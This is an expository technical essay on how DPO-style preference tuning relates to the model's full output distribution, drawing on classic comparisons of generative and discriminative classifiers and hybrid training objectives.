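# Preference margins and generative fidelity in language model fine-tuning

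## Language models as probability distributions, and what preference tuning changes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible stretch of text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the network gives to each of its tokens in turn. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class this as self-supervised learning, because the training signal comes from the text itself, without labels. Developers then fine-tune the network, usually on examples of good answers and after that on preferences. To collect preferences, people or other models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt.

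Pretraining is generative training, which uses maximum likelihood to fit the model to the distribution of the data. Much preference tuning is discriminative training, which fits the model only to distinguish between alternatives, without modelling how often each occurs. Both update the same parameters, so preference tuning can disturb the distribution learned in pretraining.

### What next-token training rewards

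When a text $y$ turns up in the training data, the model with distribution $q$ incurs a loss of $-\log q(y)$. Averaged over texts from the true distribution $p$, this is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log q(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of cross-entropy as the average number of bits needed to encode samples from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. The entropy $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for $q$ rather than $p$, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ match.

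Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. Suppose the next token is "Paris" 70 percent of the time. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). The average loss rises to 0.76 if the model gives it 0.9, and to 0.69 if it gives it 0.5. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. If training rewarded the model by the probability it gave the token that occurred, the true 0.7 would score 0.58 on average and 1.0 would score 0.70, so training would make the model overconfident.

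Other strictly proper scoring rules exist, but they need the whole distribution, which is infeasible to compute for text. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), so a response of just 100 tokens has more than $10^{510}$ possible forms. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the text that occurred. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that it is the only strictly proper rule with this property. They also explain why training token by token is enough. A model that matches every next-token distribution also matches the distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities.

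These results hold at the optimum. Real training uses finite data, and the model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. There is still some reason to expect good probabilities short of the optimum. Suppose a model puts 70 percent on its most likely answer across a set of questions but gets only 60 percent of them right. Lowering that probability on those questions would reduce the loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is available. They assume that real networks come close to this condition, which is a fairly weak assumption and is consistent with their measurements. Across Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion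 parameters, the versions that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence.

### Measuring generative fidelity

Generative fidelity is how well a tuned model still works as a probability distribution. No single number captures it, so researchers mostly rely on four measures.

Held-out log-likelihood is the average log-probability per token on text excluded from training. Papers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the negative average. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Because the entropy $H(p)$ of real text is unknown, held-out likelihood determines the KL divergence from the true distribution only up to a constant, which is enough to compare two models. The divergence between a tuned model and its reference model, the frozen copy from which preference tuning starts, is easier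 to estimate because both models output explicit probabilities. One can sample responses from the tuned model and average the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's.

Calibration error measures the gap between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. For multiple-choice questions, this probability can be read from a single token. For free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses to each question, use another language model to group those that mean the same, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, since a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery cite the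 goal of making the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated.

Diversity is the spread of what the model generates, and entropy is its most common measure. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports entropy alongside win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the tuned model's answer. Higher entropy is not always better, since random noise has the most. A natural standard is entropy calibration, which *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines as the entropy of a model's generations equaling its log loss on real responses. If the entropy is much lower than the loss, the generations are much more predictable under the model than real responses are. Calibration can fail even when held-out likelihood is excellent. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and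 Reasoning* shows that in the worst case, a tiny error in the learned distribution allows an entropy mismatch that grows without bound as generations get longer.

The last measure, and the one most users would notice, is retained capability, which compares accuracy before and after tuning on tests of facts, mathematics, code and so on.

It is less obvious what a tuned model should be faithful to. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception held by half the population. A good model should represent that the misconception is common without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject. Some loss of likelihood on ordinary web text is therefore intended. A loss of calibration or factual accuracy is harder to justify this way.

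### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one suggests just saying you were busy.

Most methods turn such verdicts into a training signal through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference:

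$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2.3 gives it a 91 percent chance. One justification for this formula is that it follows exactly if judges perceive each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

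Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses the model in two steps. Developers fit a separate reward network to the comparisons, then train the language model $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. This penalty was meant from the start to protect the model's distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward network is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and without the penalty the language model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

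This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The product no longer sums to one over all responses, so one divides it by its sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

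and calls the resulting distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model and the reward, the choice of $\pi$ affects only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero at

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In practice this is little help by itself, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

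$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute. The second is not, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. On substituting this expression for both responses, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the language model alone. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded verdicts gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

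$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

The inner bracket is the margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. DPO needs no reward network and no reinforcement learning, which explains much of its popularity. It is still maximum likelihood training, but it maximizes the likelihood of the preference labels rather than of the responses. The probabilities the model assigns to the responses affect the loss only through the margin.

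### One loss, many distributions

A prompt with only three possible answers illustrates this. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.40 to the chosen answer, 0.40 to the rejected answer and 0.20 to a third answer that appears in no comparison, and let $\beta = 1$. Because the reference probabilities of the two compared answers are equal, they cancel, and the loss is $-\log\frac{a}{a+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the tuned model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. The loss starts at $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693.

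| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Endpoint A | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.095 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Endpoint B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Both endpoints make the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a loss of $-\log\frac{10}{11}$, about 0.095. Any other distribution with that ratio would have the same loss. But the two distributions are very different. At endpoint B the chosen answer is much more likely than it was before tuning, while at endpoint A it has lost nine tenths of its probability and the model almost always gives the answer that the data contain no information about.

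The formula for the optimum implies that each endpoint is the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem for some reward function. With $\beta = 1$, that reward is the log-ratio to the reference model. The rewards for the chosen, rejected and third answers are 0.56, −1.74 and 0.14 at endpoint B, and −2.30, −4.61 and 1.56 at endpoint A. The chosen answer's reward is 2.30 above the rejected answer's at both endpoints, but the third answer's reward is 0.42 below the chosen answer's at B and 3.87 above it at A.

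Adding the same constant to the rewards of all three answers changes neither the loss nor the probabilities, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Adding a constant only to the rewards of the two answers in the pair also leaves the loss unchanged, but it moves probability to or from the third answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the second case likelihood underdetermination.

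*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme version of the example. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the two compared answers and gives the third exactly zero, yet a model with 0.1 on the chosen answer and 0.9 on the third minimises the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty could not produce that model, because the penalty would be infinite. This argument depends on the exact zero. Real language models give every response some probability, so a sufficiently wrong reward function could lead reinforcement learning to the same result. The more practical difference is that reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to responses sampled from the model during training, including ones outside the preference data, while DPO computes its loss only on the recorded pairs. In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues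 with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, does not necessarily prevent this. Fisch and colleagues consider preference pairs that share no responses, and a model with a free parameter for each response. The loss then approaches zero as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, and the chosen responses can end up with almost any positive share of the probability, however small. A larger $\beta$ can slow this process but does not change the limit. The setting is artificial, but Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets typically contain one or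 a few judgments per pair while models have billions of parameters.

More comparisons narrow the freedom. If people also compared the third answer with the chosen one, often enough to estimate the odds, the data would fix a second ratio, and two ratios determine three probabilities that sum to one. Kim and colleagues rely on the more general fact that the full set of ratios identifies a distribution uniquely. With $10^{510}$ possible responses, no dataset comes close to providing the full set. Even wide coverage may not be enough when the model cannot represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, unlimited data and perfect optimisation in which DPO learns either the right ordering or its opposite, depending on how often each pair occurs in the data.

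This does not prove that DPO damages real models, because the loss permits endpoint A but does not require it. Training starts at the reference model and takes small steps through parameters that all responses share, so the resulting model depends on the path taken, the preference pairs, and when developers stop. Researchers often see the probabilities of both responses fall during DPO. Whether that is bad depends on which responses gain probability. In a real model, "other" covers every remaining response, including close paraphrases of the chosen answer, answers better than either, and gibberish.

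The preference loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The rest of the distribution depends on the starting model, the choice of data, or an extra loss term, such as a likelihood term on the chosen responses. When does leaving the rest unconstrained do harm, and what should constrain it?

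## What the classic comparisons of generative and discriminative training showed

Statisticians studied a simpler version of this question long before language model fine-tuning. A classifier predicts a label $y$, such as spam or not spam, from an input $x$, such as the words of an email. It needs only $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, which discriminative training fits directly. Generative training fits the joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which also covers how common each kind of email is, then derives $p(y|x)$ from it. Whether the extra modeling helps depends mostly on how much data there is and how wrong the model is.

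### One model family, trained in two ways

The usual test case is a pair of simple classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Take $d$ words, and let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't. Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, and treats the words as independent once the label is known. Its log-odds for spam ($y=1$) are

$$\log\frac{p(y=1|x)}{p(y=0|x)} = \log\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\frac{p(x_i|y=1)}{p(x_i|y=0)}.$$

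Because each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, every term in the sum is a constant plus a weight times $x_i$, so the log-odds are a linear function of the features. Logistic regression uses the same linear form but chooses the weights that maximize the conditional probability of the recorded labels. It assumes nothing about how the words are distributed.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression can give different probabilities even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all email is spam, and the words "free" and "prize" always appear together, three times as often in spam as in other email. The odds that an email with both words is spam are then 3 to 1. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75. Logistic regression can split the weight between the two words and give the correct probability.

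Efron (1975) compared the two kinds of training in a setting that favors the generative one. The inputs come from one of two normal distributions with the same covariance, and the generative method, normal discriminant analysis, estimates the means and covariance of those distributions. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as effective. Lee and Wang explain in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that this measure is the limit, as data grow, of the ratio between the two methods' expected error above the best achievable rate. Both excess errors shrink in proportion to one over the number of examples, so logistic regression needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

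Lee and Wang extended the comparison to the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide geometric margin between the classes and has no probability model. When the best possible rule erred on 4 to 10 percent of cases, the support vector machine was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis. But a smoothed variant did better than logistic regression, so efficiency does not depend only on how much of the data a method models.

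Efron assumed that the generative model is correct. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped that assumption and compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. They disputed the consensus that discriminative classifiers are almost always better, but agreed that logistic regression is at least as accurate with enough data. It converges to the best linear rule, while naive Bayes converges to a linear rule that may not be the best.

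The other half of their result is that naive Bayes can need far fewer examples than logistic regression to fit its parameters. Naive Bayes estimates each word frequency separately, by counting. The chance that any one estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples. There are about $2d$ estimates, so keeping all of them accurate takes a number of examples proportional to only $\log d$. Logistic regression has to fit its weights jointly, and in the worst case it needs a number proportional to $d$. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles the number of examples for naive Bayes and multiplies the worst-case number for logistic regression by a thousand.

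The logarithmic result also requires that small errors in the estimates rarely flip the predicted label. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if, for example, a fixed share of the features carry information about the label and the features really are independent given the label. They also explain why Efron found a much smaller difference. Efron's discriminant analysis estimates a full covariance matrix, which cannot be inverted with fewer than about $d$ examples, so it cannot learn from only about $\log d$ examples.

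Together the two results predict that naive Bayes will do better on small training sets, and that logistic regression will catch up and usually overtake it as the sets grow. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The test results mostly matched the prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets that Ng and Jordan thought were too small for it to do so.

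### How robust the two regimes are

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. They found both regimes on all eight continuous datasets when the generative method assumed independent features, as Ng and Jordan's did, but on only six when it estimated the full covariance. They found both regimes on only three of the seven discrete datasets.

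Their 16 simulated datasets are more informative because the true distribution is known. When the data matched the generative method's assumptions, that method was best at every training size they tried. When the data badly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, especially with more data, and there was no convincing sign that the generative method converged faster. Xue and Titterington also doubt that the original comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression is fair, since only naive Bayes assumes independent features. Some of its fast convergence may come from that assumption rather than from generative training. They conclude that the choice should depend on whether one is more confident in one's model of $p(x,y)$ or of $p(y|x)$.

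This reading of the simulations seems right to me, but the speed advantage is not an artifact.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the sample-size result to more than two classes. They also analyzed the logistic loss used in practice, whereas Ng and Jordan had analyzed direct minimization of the error rate. They then trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on features from frozen, pretrained vision models, using two standard sets of labeled photographs. Naive Bayes converged faster in every setting, but the two regimes appeared only when the vision models had been pretrained on labeled images rather than by self-supervision.

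*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers were trained from scratch on nine text classification datasets, with training sets from 128 examples up to the full data. With one layer, only the discriminative model kept improving with more data, and the classic account's two regimes did not appear. With twelve layers, the generative models did best on small training sets and their lead shrank as data grew, as the classic account predicts. On large sets, however, a masked language model did best, and because it learns to fill in missing words, it models much of the input too. Kasa and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can learn the text and the label together, and that learning the text helps it generalize.

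They also found that, on a sentiment dataset with five levels, the discriminative model was well calibrated at every training size, while the masked model was well calibrated only with plenty of data. So discriminative training does not always ruin calibration. This model learned from the log-probability of the correct label, which is a strictly proper score, and they tested the calibration of those same label probabilities.

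### Likelihoods of parts of the data

Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, put both kinds of training into one framework, which is general enough to apply to preference pairs. They consider all possible outcomes $z=(x,y)$ and divide them into blocks. Writing $r(z)$ for the block that contains $z$, the component likelihood of an observation is its probability given that the outcome fell somewhere in its block:

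$$p_\theta(z \mid z\in r(z)) = \frac{p_\theta(z)}{\sum_{z'\in r(z)}p_\theta(z')}.$$

Raising this quantity moves probability from the rest of the block to $z$. Generative training uses a single block that contains every outcome. Discriminative training uses one block for each input $x$, containing that input with every possible label. Pseudolikelihood, a method that needs less computation for outputs with several parts, uses smaller blocks in which only one part of the output varies. A weighted sum of such components is also a valid training objective, equivalent to the multi-conditional objectives of the next section.

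Liang and Jordan judge each method by its risk $R$, the expected log loss of the fitted $p(y|x)$ on new data. If $\hat\theta$ is the parameter estimate from finite data, $\theta^\circ$ the value it would approach with unlimited data, and $R^*$ the lowest possible risk, then

$$R(\hat\theta)-R^* = \underbrace{R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^\circ)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\theta^\circ)-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

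Estimation error comes from having too little data, and approximation error from the model and the training method.

When the model is well specified, all three methods have zero approximation error, so only estimation error matters. Liang and Jordan prove that, in this case, a method with one set of larger blocks has asymptotic estimation error no higher than that of a method with smaller blocks nested inside them. This is because an observation is more informative about a parameter when the corresponding feature varies more within the block, and it varies more in a larger block. The theorem covers exponential families, a broad class of models that includes logistic regression but not neural networks.

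The smallest example has a binary input and a binary label. The model gives the outcomes $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta_0}$, $1$ and $e^{\theta_1}$, and the true distribution makes all four equally likely. With $n$ examples, the expected estimation error is about $\frac{3}{4n}$ for generative training and $\frac{1}{n}$ for discriminative training, so discriminative training needs a third more data to reach the same error. It needs more because it ignores how often each input occurs, which carries information about the parameters since input 0 has probability proportional to $1+e^{\theta_0}$ and input 1 to $1+e^{\theta_1}$.

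The same link can do harm in a variant of the example that Liang and Jordan do not work through. If input 0 occurs 90 percent of the time and the label is still a fair coin flip, the model cannot represent this distribution, because it forces $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to be equally likely. With unlimited data, generative training gives label 1 a probability of 0.64 after input 0 and 0.17 after input 1, for a log loss of 0.76. Discriminative training finds the correct 0.5 in both cases, for a log loss of 0.69.

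Liang and Jordan prove this reversal in general. Under misspecification, discriminative training has both lower approximation error and lower asymptotic estimation error. Its approximation error is lower because it minimizes the same risk they use to judge the result. Its estimation error shrinks like $1/n$, because the slope of the risk is zero at its minimum and a small error in the parameters therefore has only a second-order effect. Generative training generally converges to a point where the slope is not zero, so its estimation error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Liang and Jordan caution that the asymptotic comparison exaggerates the difference. If the model is only slightly wrong, generative training should still do better at moderate sample sizes.

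Liang and Jordan checked the reversal on part-of-speech tagging, where a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. On newspaper text, which their simple model does not describe correctly, discriminative training reached 95.6 percent test accuracy and generative training 93.5 percent. They then sampled artificial sentences from the fitted generative model, so that the model was correct by construction. On these sentences, generative training had higher accuracy, 89.8 percent against 87.9, and lower log loss, 7.3 against 12.4. The comparison is partly confounded by training set size, since the artificial set had 1,000 sentences and the real one 38,000, and a smaller set also favors generative training.

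### A preference pair as a very small block

For a language model, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers maximizes $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, so its blocks each contain one prompt with every possible response. The preference loss uses far smaller ones. In the DPO loss, set $\beta=1$ and let the reference model give every response the same probability. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is

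$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x,\; y\in\{y_w,y_l\}\big).$$

This is the component likelihood of the chosen response in a block of two, meaning its probability given that one of the two responses occurred. This equivalence follows from the definitions and is not a result from Liang and Jordan. With a realistic reference model or another $\beta$, the same formula holds for a distribution proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$, not for the language model.

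A block of two responses leaves nearly everything unmodeled. The verdict on a pair carries at most one bit of information, while a model with a perplexity of 10 needs about 332 bits to encode a 100-token response. Liang and Jordan's theorems assume that the data can identify the parameters, but the data here can't, as the earlier example with three answers showed. Part of the distribution therefore can't be estimated at all, whereas under the theorems' assumption small blocks only require somewhat more data.

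The analogy is also loose because preference data arise differently. Liang and Jordan assume that outcomes come from the true distribution and that each component then conditions on part of them. In preference data, somebody first picks two responses, and a judge then chooses between them. The two procedures match in the relevant way if judges follow the Luce choice rule, picking each option with probability proportional to its weight in some implicit distribution. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) analyzes DPO under this rule. Even then, the implicit distribution describes what judges prefer, which need not resemble the distribution of text that people write.

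Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if chosen responses come from a distribution $p_+$ and rejected ones come independently from $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the score $\log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}$, up to a constant. This score reflects how much more often a response is chosen than rejected, but loses information about how common the response is overall. A response that makes up 10 percent of chosen answers and 1 percent of rejected ones gets the same score as one that makes up 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent.

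### Training by one criterion and testing by another

The classic result is that discriminative training should win when the model is misspecified and data is plentiful. It supports preference tuning only where people use the model to do what the loss rewards, because Liang and Jordan's proof depends on training and testing by the same criterion. Preference tuning does meet the other two conditions, since language models are surely misspecified and large preference datasets exist.

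A reward network meets this condition fairly well, since it is trained to score one response above another, but its accuracy still depends on which comparisons it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested all of them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82 percent of the pairs correctly. Two models trained mostly on safety comparisons ranked 74 and 75 percent correctly, despite margins nearly as large. The model trained on the SHP dataset had smaller margins but reached 78 percent, apparently because its comparisons better covered the differences between test responses.

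A tuned language model is instead used to sample responses, which depend on its whole distribution. The two endpoints in the three-answer example had the same preference loss, but the log loss on the chosen answer was 0.36 at endpoint B and 3.2 at endpoint A, so the argument for lower approximation error fails. The argument for faster convergence also fails, because the slope of that log loss need not be zero at the minimum of the preference loss.

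DPO's criterion can differ from ranking by the model's own probabilities because it measures the margin relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, and $\beta=0.1$. Tuning that raises the margin from 0 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51, but the rejected response is still 1.8 times as likely as the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a loss of at most 0.6 on a pair guarantees the correct ranking, but only if the reference model did not already favor the rejected response.

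The classic argument supports likelihood training when the test is generative fidelity. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes log loss on responses, which is also the held-out test criterion, and its blocks are larger. This doesn't settle which objective makes a better assistant, because log-likelihood on a set of responses measures how typical an answer is, and people want good answers. Neither loss directly measures whether people like what the model produces.

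Liang and Jordan suggest two ways to get some benefits of both kinds of training. One is to use blocks of intermediate size, which for preferences could mean ranking several responses to a prompt instead of two. The other is to use a weighted sum of components, such as the preference loss plus a likelihood term on the chosen responses. In their framework, if the model is well-specified, all the components have the same optimum, so the weights affect only how efficiently training uses the data.

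Preference data generally lack this property. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from $p_+$ and $p_-$, the result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the optimum of DPO with $\beta=1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p_+/p_-$, while the optimum of the likelihood term is $p_+$. The two coincide only if the rejected responses are distributed like samples from the reference model. Otherwise the two terms have different optima even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, and the result of training depends on their relative weight.

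## How the classic hybrids combined the two kinds of training

Researchers combined generative and discriminative training long before preference tuning. They mostly wanted classifiers that were as accurate as discriminatively trained ones but needed fewer labeled examples. Some added the two log-likelihoods, and others gave each kind of training its own parameters. A preference loss with a likelihood term also adds a discriminative objective to a generative one, so the older results apply to it fairly directly.

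### One set of parameters, two likelihoods

Bouchard and Triggs (2004), in *The Tradeoff Between Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, take a generative model with parameters $\theta$ and interpolate between its two kinds of training. Their objective is a convex combination, meaning a weighted average, of the joint and conditional log-likelihoods:

$$\ell_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y|x) = \log p_\theta(y|x) + \lambda\log p_\theta(x).$$

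Setting $\lambda=1$ gives generative training and $\lambda=0$ gives discriminative training. The second form follows because $\log p(x,y)=\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$. In that form the label term always has full weight, and $\lambda$ only sets the weight on modeling the inputs. Bouchard and Triggs present the blend as a compromise between the bias of generative training, which comes from a wrong model, and the variance of discriminative training, which comes from limited data. They found that an intermediate setting was often best.

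Xue (2008), in *Aspects of Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, tested the blend on simulated data from two normal distributions with four features, using 50 to 250 training examples. The generative model assumed that the features were independent and had the same variances in both classes. When this assumption held, purely generative training was generally best. In the three settings where it did not, some intermediate $\lambda$ beat both purely generative and purely discriminative training. However, Xue found the best $\lambda$ by looking at test error, while a practitioner would have to find it from the training data.

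McCallum, Pal and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Conditional Learning*, use a slightly different sum:

$$\alpha\log p_\theta(y|x)+\beta\log p_\theta(x|y).$$

(This $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) If the class frequencies $p(y)$ are known, Bayes' rule turns this into $(\alpha+\beta)\log p_\theta(y|x)+\beta\log p_\theta(x)$ plus a constant, which is the objective of Bouchard and Triggs with $\lambda=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

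McCallum and colleagues compared three ways of training essentially the same simple document classifier: naive Bayes, logistic regression and the multi-conditional objective. They used ten text collections, each with a full and a reduced vocabulary, for 20 datasets in total. Mean accuracy was 86.5 percent for naive Bayes, 87.7 for logistic regression and 89.4 for the multi-conditional objective, which beat both others on 15 datasets. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 82.7 against 82.6 percent on film reviews, but others were large, such as the rise from 89.6 to 94.6 percent on financial web pages with the reduced vocabulary, which nearly halved the error.

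The logistic regression in this comparison already had a Gaussian prior, which regularizes the model by pulling every weight toward zero. McCallum and colleagues conclude that modeling a document's words constrains the weights more usefully than a general preference for small ones. They also report better confidence estimates on 10 of the 15 datasets they checked, measured by the area under the accuracy/coverage curve. This curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the share of documents it labels, starting with those it is most confident about. It uses confidence only to rank the documents, so a model can score well and still be badly calibrated.

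The hybrid was quite sensitive to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which McCallum and colleagues chose by cross-validation. The objective is also no longer convex, so training can stop at a poor local optimum, and the starting parameters sometimes mattered. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, Druck, Pal and colleagues (2007) explain why the weights are hard to interpret. One term is a probability over a few labels and the other is a probability over thousands of words, so their scales differ greatly. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore do not mean a 60/40 split of influence. They fixed the generative weight at 1 and searched discriminative weights from 100 to 10 million.

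The best generative weight can be very small. Kelm, Pal and McCallum (2006), in *Combining Generative and Discriminative Methods for Pixel Classification with Multi-Conditional Learning*, trained models to separate foreground from background pixels in 50 photographs. When the label term had a weight of 1, a generative weight of about 0.01 consistently gave good test accuracy. Pure discriminative training fitted the training pixels well but did worse on new ones, especially with few training examples, the usual sign of overfitting.

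### Most parameters generative, a few discriminative

Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, divide the parameters instead of adding the losses. They estimate the word probabilities of naive Bayes by counting, as usual. Then they split each document into regions, such as the subject line and body of a message, and learn one weight per region discriminatively:

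$$p_\theta(y=1|x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{r}\theta_r b_r\Big),\qquad b_r=\frac{1}{n_r}\log\frac{\hat p(x^r|y=1)}{\hat p(x^r|y=0)}.$$

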